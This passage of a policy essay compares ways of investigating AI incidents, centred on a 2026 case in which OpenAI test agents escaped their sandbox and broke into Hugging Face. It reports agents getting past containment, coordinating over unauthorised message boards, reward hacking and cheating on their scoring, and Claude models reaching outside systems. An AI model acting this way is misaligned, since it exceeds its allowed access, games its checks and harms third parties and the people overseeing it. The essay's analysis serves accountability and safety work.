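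Private plaintiffs can sue as well. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group is seeking no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Compensation matters more in other cases. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults.

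### Whether the two parties told different stories

Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same account of the break-in. Bird and her fellow Republicans said OpenAI ran dangerous tests without reasonable controls, failed to check its sandbox and had ample warning. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Casar found "significant security errors" at OpenAI and in the third-party software it relied on. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the break-in a foreseeable failure of governance, though he also blamed a system that leaves safety to voluntary measures.

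They disagreed much more about what to do. At Hawley's hearing, the Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, while the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Hawley, at odds with much of his party, planned a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

Both political parties looked at the same evidence and reached similar conclusions, which is encouraging. But they mainly agreed on who was to blame, and both could be overlooking other causes. If OpenAI is right that every major laboratory has this problem, a better sandbox at one company will not remove the cause. A state that is suing OpenAI has little reason to investigate that possibility, because it would help OpenAI's defense. Casar's group asked for the task prompt and the scoring incentives, which might explain why the agents chose to cheat,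 but OpenAI did not release them.

Prosecutors can also settle on a culprit early. When Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an inquiry into ChatGPT's part in a university shooting (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*), he was already saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He may turn out to be right about OpenAI's responsibility, but the investigation was supposed to determine that.

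Criminal law may also be poorly suited to AI incidents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking statutes were written for human culprits and often require proof of intent. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ohm preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if nobody can prove it was careless. That would make compensation easier to get, but courts would have less need to find out what went wrong inside the company.

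### The House inquiry into COVID-19

The agreement over OpenAI might not hold in an inquiry into the government's own decisions. The House of Representatives investigated the COVID-19 pandemic twice and produced very different accounts. A select subcommittee under the Democrat James Clyburn concentrated on the Trump administration's response and reported in December 2022. After Republicans won the House, a new subcommittee under Brad Wenstrup examined the origin of the virus, the research that American agencies had funded, and the harm done by lockdowns and school closures.

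Over two years, Wenstrup's subcommittee held 25 hearings or meetings and reviewed more than a million pages of documents. In December 2024 its Republican majority concluded, in a report of more than 500 pages, that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Democrats said in their own report that the investigation had failed to establish where the virus came from, and they accused the Republicans of using the question to attack scientists and health officials.

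The Republicans had some real evidence, such as the Wuhan laboratory's work on related viruses under weak safety precautions. But their argument that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by then was poor, because scientists have often needed many years to find the animal source of a virus, and China restricted the search. US intelligence agencies were also divided on the virus's origin, most of them with low confidence. The evidence that might have settled the question was in China, where a congressional subpoena has no force.

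Both parties did criticise EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit group that had passed federal money to the Wuhan laboratory, and the health department suspended the group's funding in May 2024. As with OpenAI, Republicans and Democrats could agree that one organisation had behaved badly, but they disagreed about the larger explanation, which would have reflected on their own leaders.

An AI inquiry could split in the same way. If a serious failure followed the leniency the White House urged in November, the president's party would have reason to blame the developer, and his opponents to blame the policy. Whichever party controlled the committee would choose the witnesses and could publish a report without the other party's votes.

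### Should evidence given for learning be used for blame?

Casar says OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. A prosecutor would see possible recklessness, while a safety investigator would ask why continuing seemed reasonable to the people on duty. Perhaps the systems produced false alarms every day, or nobody knew who had the authority to stop the tests. The engineers who saw the alerts could explain this best, but a sensible lawyer would tell them to say very little if their words might be read out in court.

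Alabama's subpoena shows the same difficulty. Its eighth request is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Alabama had joined the demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and these people may be the best witnesses to what the company knew. But an engineer who expects a state to obtain her name may hesitate to put her next warning in writing.

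*Protected testimony* is evidence given to an investigator that the law bars from lawsuits, prosecutions or publication. Aviation has the oldest system of this kind. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors may still do that in separate proceedings. Investigators must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings from being used for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to the current investigation and future ones.

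In the United States, NTSB reports cannot be used as evidence in damages suits, but the board applies this bar only to the report that contains its conclusions, not to the investigators' factual reports. NTSB employees can testify about facts they observed, but may not give their opinion of the cause. A family suing an airline over a death can therefore still use those facts, the airline's documents and testimony from experts the family hires.

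England gives witnesses stronger protection in health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in its present form in October 2023, can require people to give it information, which is then held in a legal "safe space". The body may not normally pass this material to employers, regulators or the police, but it can disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material disclosed has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations. Patients' groups objected that the safe space could keep families from learning what had happened to their own relatives.

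Their objection is stronger for AI companies. A nurse who admits a mistake may lose her job, but a developer with good lawyers can survive a lawsuit, and secrecy protects its reputation as well as its staff. Protecting testimony can also make a prosecution fail. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, limited immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but he went free after an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial.

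British courts have found a workable compromise. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, killing 11 people. The police wanted the cockpit film and the pilot's statements to accident investigators. The High Court released the film but not the statements, because releasing them might stop other pilots from talking. The distinction makes sense, since a camera records the same thing whether or not a prosecutor will watch the film later. Prosecutors still put the pilot on trial, and the jury acquitted him.

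It is harder to say how much witnesses' candour depends on protection. Britain does not exclude accident reports from damages suits as strictly as the United States does. In 2014 the Court of Appeal let a dead passenger's family use one, although the government and the airline industry had warned that this would discourage witnesses. British investigators have continued to complete investigations since then, which suggests that the warning was exaggerated, but nobody knows how many witnesses have withheld information.

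Applied to AI, the Shoreham distinction would protect interviews with engineers but leave AI agents' transcripts and the company's existing records open to courts. The possibility that a plaintiff may read a transcript does not change what it records. But the company might respond by keeping fewer transcripts, so this approach only works if the law requires it to keep them.

The safe harbour that Kara proposed for GovAI applies earlier, when a company is deciding whether to report. Critics can fairly ask what a company would avoid by reporting. If OpenAI had reported the break-in within a day, that should have counted in its favour, but it would be hard to justify stopping Hugging Face from suing or California from asking whether OpenAI had misled the public.

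Protection for companies that report their own failures could be limited as it is in aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. A similar rule for AI would cover an escape that the developer caught before its agents reached anyone else's systems, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have a reason to disclose near misses, and victims would keep their right to sue.

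## The case for outside researchers invited by the developer

Three outside researchers were working in OpenAI's offices two days before Congress sent its first letter about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had invited them and agreed with them on what they would investigate. They had no subpoena and no legal right to be there. They published their report on 26 August, five days before OpenAI answered Casar and almost twelve weeks before California sued.

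A voluntary review needs only an agreement between two organisations, not a new law. A week after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, METR described how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. OpenAI's own inquiry was still going on, so the researchers could request data while OpenAI's staff were collecting it.

METR could start quickly because it already knew the subject. According to its list of updates, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, before its release in June. Earlier in the year, one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Few people outside the developers have this kind of experience. A new federal board would have to recruit from the same small group and compete with the salaries developers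 pay.

Companies also share more with people who cannot fine them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and explained how it monitored its own use of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what confidential information could appear in the public version. By contrast, Bonta said California's subpoenas to OpenAI produced mostly public or redacted material. The comparison is a little unfair because Bonta was a likely plaintiff and METR was not, but that difference also gave OpenAI less reason to be guarded with METR.

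This trust has little legal protection. The researchers gave OpenAI a private report with far more quotations from the agents than the public one, and a court could probably order the company to hand it over. A company also has to believe that the researchers it invites can keep its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

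### Six days at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's July hacking test were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those broke into Hugging Face's systems in an attack that lasted several days. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had said they were looking for the answers.

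Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail, which makes the review a useful test of what an invited investigator can do.

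OpenAI planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. The researchers worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will include many agents that attacked Hugging Face but may miss others that knew about the attack and didn't take part. In their first draft, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They still noted gaps in their second draft. On a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search, meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

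Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The outside researchers could not examine all the evidence. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the attack, so that neither they nor its own researchers could use it. The outsiders also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data, so they needed to know roughly what to ask for, just as the NTSB would have needed to know about Boeing's fuel tank study to request it.

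METR followed its usual policy of taking no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. The researchers used about $400,000 worth in six days because they needed AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. Credits are less worrying than cash, since METR could not spend them on salaries, but they left the investigators dependent on OpenAI for their main tool. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with the analysis until the company gave the researchers a version of the models without them. The company also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute by a factor of ten.

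### What OpenAI left out of scope

OpenAI set the period for the review. It began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and ended on 13 July, when OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. The researchers were not free to check the start date, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later.

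These dates excluded two episodes that OpenAI had described at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI said there that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they had continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. The researchers also could not ask whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

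METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow ones that METR had proposed the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. A yes answer to it would shift some of the blame from the company's safeguards to the test, but the question was still worth asking because the test's makers had accidentally included impossible tasks.

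METR had also proposed asking whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out all three questions, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers could therefore say a lot about the agents but very little about the people who ran them. Under similar terms, the Columbia board could not have gone on from a piece of foam to investigate NASA's managers and budget, as it did.

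OpenAI also published its own report, which used some of the outsiders' findings. The outside report concentrates on the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together. OpenAI wrote about both the incident and what comes next, and its public statements cover a period from May to after the middle of July. Nobody outside the company checked that wider account as part of this review. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims. A reader could easily assume that the researchers confirmed OpenAI's report, but they vouch only for their answers to seven questions about a period of less than three weeks. The public still has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about its safeguards and its response.

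In an NTSB investigation the manufacturer is the board's guest. At OpenAI the investigators were the guests.

### Writing with the next invitation in mind

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

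The researchers opened their report by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they had marked. This was sensible, because readers who cannot see what is missing at least know whether the researchers thought it mattered.

The more serious problem is that investigators may leave out or tone down findings on their own. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the researchers made changes in response.

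It was honest to disclose this in the footnote. The 9/11 Commission also softened its criticism, but the public found out only because the Commission's general counsel later told a reporter. However, the footnote does not identify the judgement calls, so readers cannot allow for them.

The researchers reply that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and say it shared more data when they asked. There is good reason to believe them about the facts. Their report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company, which reflects badly on OpenAI, and OpenAI could have ended their visit after two days and left them with 285 transcripts. Any effect of the relationship is more likely to be in the report's wording, or in criticisms the researchers considered and dropped.

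Critics of OpenAI's handling of the incident were less satisfied. Casar disliked being referred to published reports, including those by the outside researchers. Hawley objected to the redactions in OpenAI's own report. Arnold and Llerena's complaint was that every examination had depended on OpenAI's consent.

A narrow voluntary review can do harm if a company uses it to turn away broader questions, even when everything in the review is correct. Casar's complaint illustrates this risk. He had asked OpenAI how often its agents had exceeded their limits in the past year, and the company referred him to researchers who had agreed not to look into that.

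Arnold and Llerena's objection is the hardest to answer. OpenAI widened access when the researchers asked, but if it had refused, they could have done little except say so publicly. A company with more to hide could refuse, or never invite anyone. One successful visit is good evidence that the method can work with a cooperative developer, but not that it would work in the cases where an investigator is needed most.

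### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement, on better terms, for METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

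The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's dates mostly prevented, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms would let METR look for a wider pattern, one of the main subjects missing from the OpenAI review. But Anthropic still chose the four incidents, and they do not include the State Department visa applications.

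A company that knows an outsider will read its records has a good reason to read them more carefully first. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases of similar severity.

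Anthropic also corrected its own explanation before METR had reported. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Still, the first explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells the models, and an outside reader brought in early might have challenged it sooner.

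As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. Its list of updates showed none on 23 November, but that is weak evidence because the list also omitted the August report on OpenAI. If the eight weeks began in September, they ended in November, though the two sides may have extended them. Anthropic's terms were clearly better on time and access, but nobody outside can yet say whether they led to a better investigation. How much of the result Anthropic may redact is also unclear.

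### More access and more redactions

An arrangement separate from the incident investigation gives some idea of what is possible. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's to assess the risks of Anthropic's models in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

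These rules seem to restrict the company more than the earlier ones did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

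METR used the new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern, and it allowed METR to tell readers about the redactions and list important evidence it could not discuss. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

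Better access will often cause this problem, because a company's most revealing evidence tends to be what it most wants to keep from competitors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI review, warned against relying on opaque judgement. In Cotra's view, the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe, and researchers cannot develop safety standards without seeing the evidence. Her argument applies to incidents too. If METR told the public that a sandbox had failed for a secret reason, other developers could not check their own sandboxes for the same fault.

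Some critics would not trust METR's judgement even with the evidence attached. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds only powers that Anthropic can take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

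METR is funded by donations and says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive financially if a developer stopped inviting it, but it would lose the access that makes its work valuable. Some of the familiarity that worries Gyges also persuades companies to let METR in, and strangers who replaced its staff would probably see less.

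Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot make its examiners leave. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

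## Mandate: how an investigator can report several causes

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could not report any cause in the company's training or safeguards, however strong the evidence. A law creating a public investigator would similarly limit which failures the investigator could examine, which causes it could look for and how far back it could trace them.

### Where the chain of causes ends

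The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that investigators decide on practical grounds where to stop tracing causes back. They tend to stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach a familiar explanation such as a careless worker, or when they reach something they know how to fix. None of these is a reason to think that earlier causes mattered less.

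In December 1995 an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, turned towards the mountains and crashed, killing 159 people. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart identified it as R, so a pilot typed R into the flight computer, where that letter stood for a different beacon near Bogotá. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* lists seven explanations for this one mistake. Two concern the pilots, who did not check the entry or its effect on their course. The other five are that the chart and the computer used different codes, that the computer did not warn the crew that the beacon was distant, that the airline had not trained crews to expect duplicate codes, that the supplier of the charts and data had not told airlines about the mismatch, and that no worldwide standard covered such databases.

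All seven are plausible, and an investigator could stop at any of them. An investigator who stops at the unchecked entry blames the pilots, one who stops at the training blames the airline, and one who goes on to the missing standard also implicates the regulators. Leveson adds that people who want someone to blame often stop at the first suitable candidate. In her review of recent aerospace accidents involving software, most of the reports ended after assigning blame, usually to the operators.

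The usual test of whether something caused an accident is whether the accident would have happened but for it. This "but for" test usefully rules out conditions that made no difference, but it still counts far too many conditions as causes. The Cali crash, for example, would not have happened but for the mountains. The test also fails when each of two causes was enough on its own. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the test counts neither fire as a cause.

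Leveson describes a related problem at Bhopal, in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. A maintenance worker had left out a metal disk while washing some pipes, and without that omission the leak would probably not have happened that night. But the company had switched off the plant's refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Leveson argues that something else would have set off an accident if the worker had not, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. An investigator can partly fix the but-for test by applying it twice, once to the event and once to events of that kind. Bhopal would probably have had a disaster on another day even without the worker's mistake, but it might not have had one at all if the plant had been well run.

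### Asking which controls failed

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, prefers to start with the controls that should have kept a system safe and ask why each did not. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies this to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

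She works upwards through four levels:

1. The physical controls worked as their designers intended, but the design was flawed. A device that kept liquid out of the exhaust system also trapped the gas.
2. The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. They had no training in starting the plant, expected alarms during a restart, and could not see how fast the temperature was rising.
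3. Managers let operators without the right experience write the instructions. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, because scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.
4. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents, and did not act when it departed from its own safety system.

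An investigator who stopped at the second level would have blamed the operators and perhaps recommended better training, and the untested catalyst would have stayed in use. It had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, but those happened not to end in explosions.

The method's main advantage is that investigators know which questions to ask while witnesses still remember the answers. Leveson could not find out why Shell's designers had left the operators without automatic help, because the original report did not give the reason. But an investigator who looks for an inadequate control at every level will nearly always find one, especially in hindsight, and the method does not measure how much each one mattered. Leveson also developed the method herself, and the best comparison she cites tested a related technique for predicting hazards at a fertiliser plant rather than explaining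 an accident.

### Does "probable cause" favour a single cause?

The NTSB can list contributing factors after the probable cause, which encourages its members to single out one cause and treat the rest as secondary.

Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow counted the causes in reports on major American aviation accidents from 1996 to 2003. Human error was the most common. Management and regulation appeared in many reports too, but more often as contributing factors than as primary causes. Critics of the probable cause statement would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if crews' mistakes really had mattered more.

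Canada's Transportation Safety Board lists its findings on causes and contributing factors together, without issuing a probable cause or choosing a principal one. It reports separately on risks that it noticed but could not connect to the accident. Canadian law forbids the board to assign fault, but also bars it from withholding a cause merely because readers might infer fault from it. The second rule is a sensible answer to companies that object to unfavorable findings by calling them blame.

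Australia's investigators mostly avoid the word "cause" and report contributing factors instead. A factor counts as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. The last condition lets them include the factors behind other factors. At Cali, poor training would count because it helps to explain the pilot's mistake, even though it did not directly turn the aircraft.

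The Canadian and Australian formats suit AI better, but the joint dissenters in the financial crisis inquiry complained of the dangers of an unranked list. Readers of a long list can still choose the cause that suits them. The American format can also produce a broad answer. The NTSB attributed the Washington collision mainly to the FAA, although the helicopter crew had been flying too high. That was the members' choice, and other members might have given a narrower answer.

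### What investigators expect to find

Investigators rarely begin with an open mind, and they may not notice. MacLean (2010) surveyed professional investigators of industrial accidents and found that they typically knew the people, jobs and equipment involved, and considered this knowledge largely helpful. MacLean then ran a mock investigation twice, once with undergraduates and once with professionals. Beforehand, some participants read information that cast doubt on the worker's safety record, while others read information that cast doubt on the machine. This affected the conclusions of professionals as well as undergraduates. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay later published this work in a psychology journal as *Investigating Industrial Investigation* (2013).

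Bias can also affect which evidence an investigator asks for. Many earlier experiments gave people a finished story and asked who was at fault. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) instead had participants decide what information to acquire, as real investigators must. The researchers stress that companies respond to the causes an analyst names, whether or not those were the real causes. Management is therefore unlikely to change if the analyst never asks about it.

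After an AI failure, a security engineer might look first at the sandbox, while a researcher who studies deceptive models might start with the transcripts. The tools have biases too. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, and a second reviewer running on the same kind of system suggested the first might have been too harsh.

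MacLean's results suggest that experienced people are unlikely to correct for this without help. A mandate can help by requiring investigators to write down the rival explanations before they decide what evidence to collect.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving vehicle had killed a pedestrian. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

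Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reports that the software could not anticipate jaywalkers and that its designers had not built it to brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency brakes while its own system was driving. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB established from video that she looked up about one second before the impact.

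The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Keith Laing reported in The Detroit News that the vote was unanimous. The members then listed contributing factors at Uber, in Herzberg's conduct and in Arizona's government. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports six recommendations, which the table matches to the causes they address.

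| Cause | Level | Place in the board's account | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was distracted by her phone | Individual | Probable cause | None to her |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement | Individual | Contributing | None |
| The software handled jaywalkers badly, with the factory brakes off | Design | In the findings, but not in the statement of cause | None specifically on design |
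| Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised operators weakly and did little about their overreliance on automation | Company | Contributing | Uber should finish building a safety management system |
| Arizona oversaw testing too loosely | State government | Contributing | Arizona should require a safety plan and have experts review it before granting a permit. The association of state vehicle agencies should urge other states to do the same |
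| No federal agency had to approve test plans | Federal government | Not in the statement of cause | The road safety regulator, NHTSA, should require safety assessments and evaluate them |

The board made six recommendations, none of them to the person whose conduct was the probable cause. Five went to governments or to the association that represents state vehicle agencies, including two to NHTSA, which the statement of cause did not mention. The board therefore had two stop rules, tracing causes only a short way back when it named the probable cause and much further when it decided what should change.

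The second was more useful. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, so the board was right to count her distraction as a cause. But people watching a machine that nearly always works will sometimes stop paying attention, and Uber had removed the second person who used to sit in each car. A replacement operator would have had the same dull job.

The statement of cause did not stop trade papers from criticising Uber, as ISHN's headline shows. Prosecutors took a narrower view. In 2019 they decided they had no basis for charging the company, and the next year they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Both charging decisions may have been legally correct, but anyone who followed only the criminal case would have learned very little about why the car did not brake.

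### The Hugging Face break-in

Enough is public about the July 2026 incident to make a similar table, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. "Established" means good evidence shows that the condition existed and helped cause the break-in. "Likely" means the condition existed and probably contributed, and "unknown" means nobody outside the company can tell yet.

| Possible cause | Level | Status | Possible repair |
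|---|---|---|---|
| Agents went on after recognising that they were outside their task | Model | Established | Train and test models to stop at such limits |
| Training had rewarded cheating and probing for weaknesses | Training | Likely | Find and remove such rewards |
| The test included tasks that no model had solved | Test design | Likely | Remove broken tasks and let agents report that they are stuck |
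| Agents misjudged how the test was scored | Test design | Likely | Tell agents how the test is scored |
| OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products | Company | Likely | Use stronger containment whenever safeguards are off |
| The sandbox depended on shared software with an unknown flaw | Company and supplier | Established | Add barriers that do not depend on one another |
| Staff continued or resumed testing after warnings | Company | Established | Decide in advance who must stop a test, and when |
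| Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and users had exposed their passwords | Other organisations | Established | Fix the flaws and replace the passwords |
| Competition or deadlines made managers accept more risk | Management | Unknown | Depends on what the records show |
| No public authority set or checked containment standards | Government | Unknown | Possibly a binding standard |

The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model, and found that the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses. Some were rewarded for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI says this may have made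 the model more likely to try similar things in July. The explanation is plausible, and somewhat more credible because it reflects poorly on OpenAI. But no outsider has checked it, and proving it would require experiments on the model and its training data.

Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues independently found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. However, OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked, and they presumably worked longest on tasks they could not solve. Rerunning the test without those tasks, and then with a shorter time limit, could separate the effect of impossible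 tasks from the effect of working longer.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions online, while the outside researchers thought the agents wanted clues about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had a general way to produce the right answers, but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. If the outside researchers are right, a plain description of the scoring might have removed the motive, but hiding the answers better would not have.

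OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments in which adding the instructions and software from its products could cut its models' tendency to attack other systems by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that testing the models without those additions mattered a great deal. The company has an interest in that result because it reassures customers, and nobody else has repeated the experiments.

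The warnings are well documented. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline, then resumed testing two days later. Casar is right to complain that the tests continued both times, although he omits the July pause. If OpenAI had kept the tests shut down, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face on 11 July.

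It is less clear why the staff decided as they did. According to OpenAI, the people who investigated on 27 June recognised that agents were using a message board, but the leaders handling the July alarm did not know about it. Important information did not reach the people who needed it, as at Three Mile Island and Moerdijk. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signals. An investigator would want to know whether the June finding went into a report, who could have read it, and what the company would have lost by waiting.

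### The one-cause versions

Each popular explanation draws on a few rows of the table. Those who blame a careless laboratory rely on the sandbox and the ignored warnings, both of which are established. But a company that fixed only those would still have a model that had been rewarded for getting round limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

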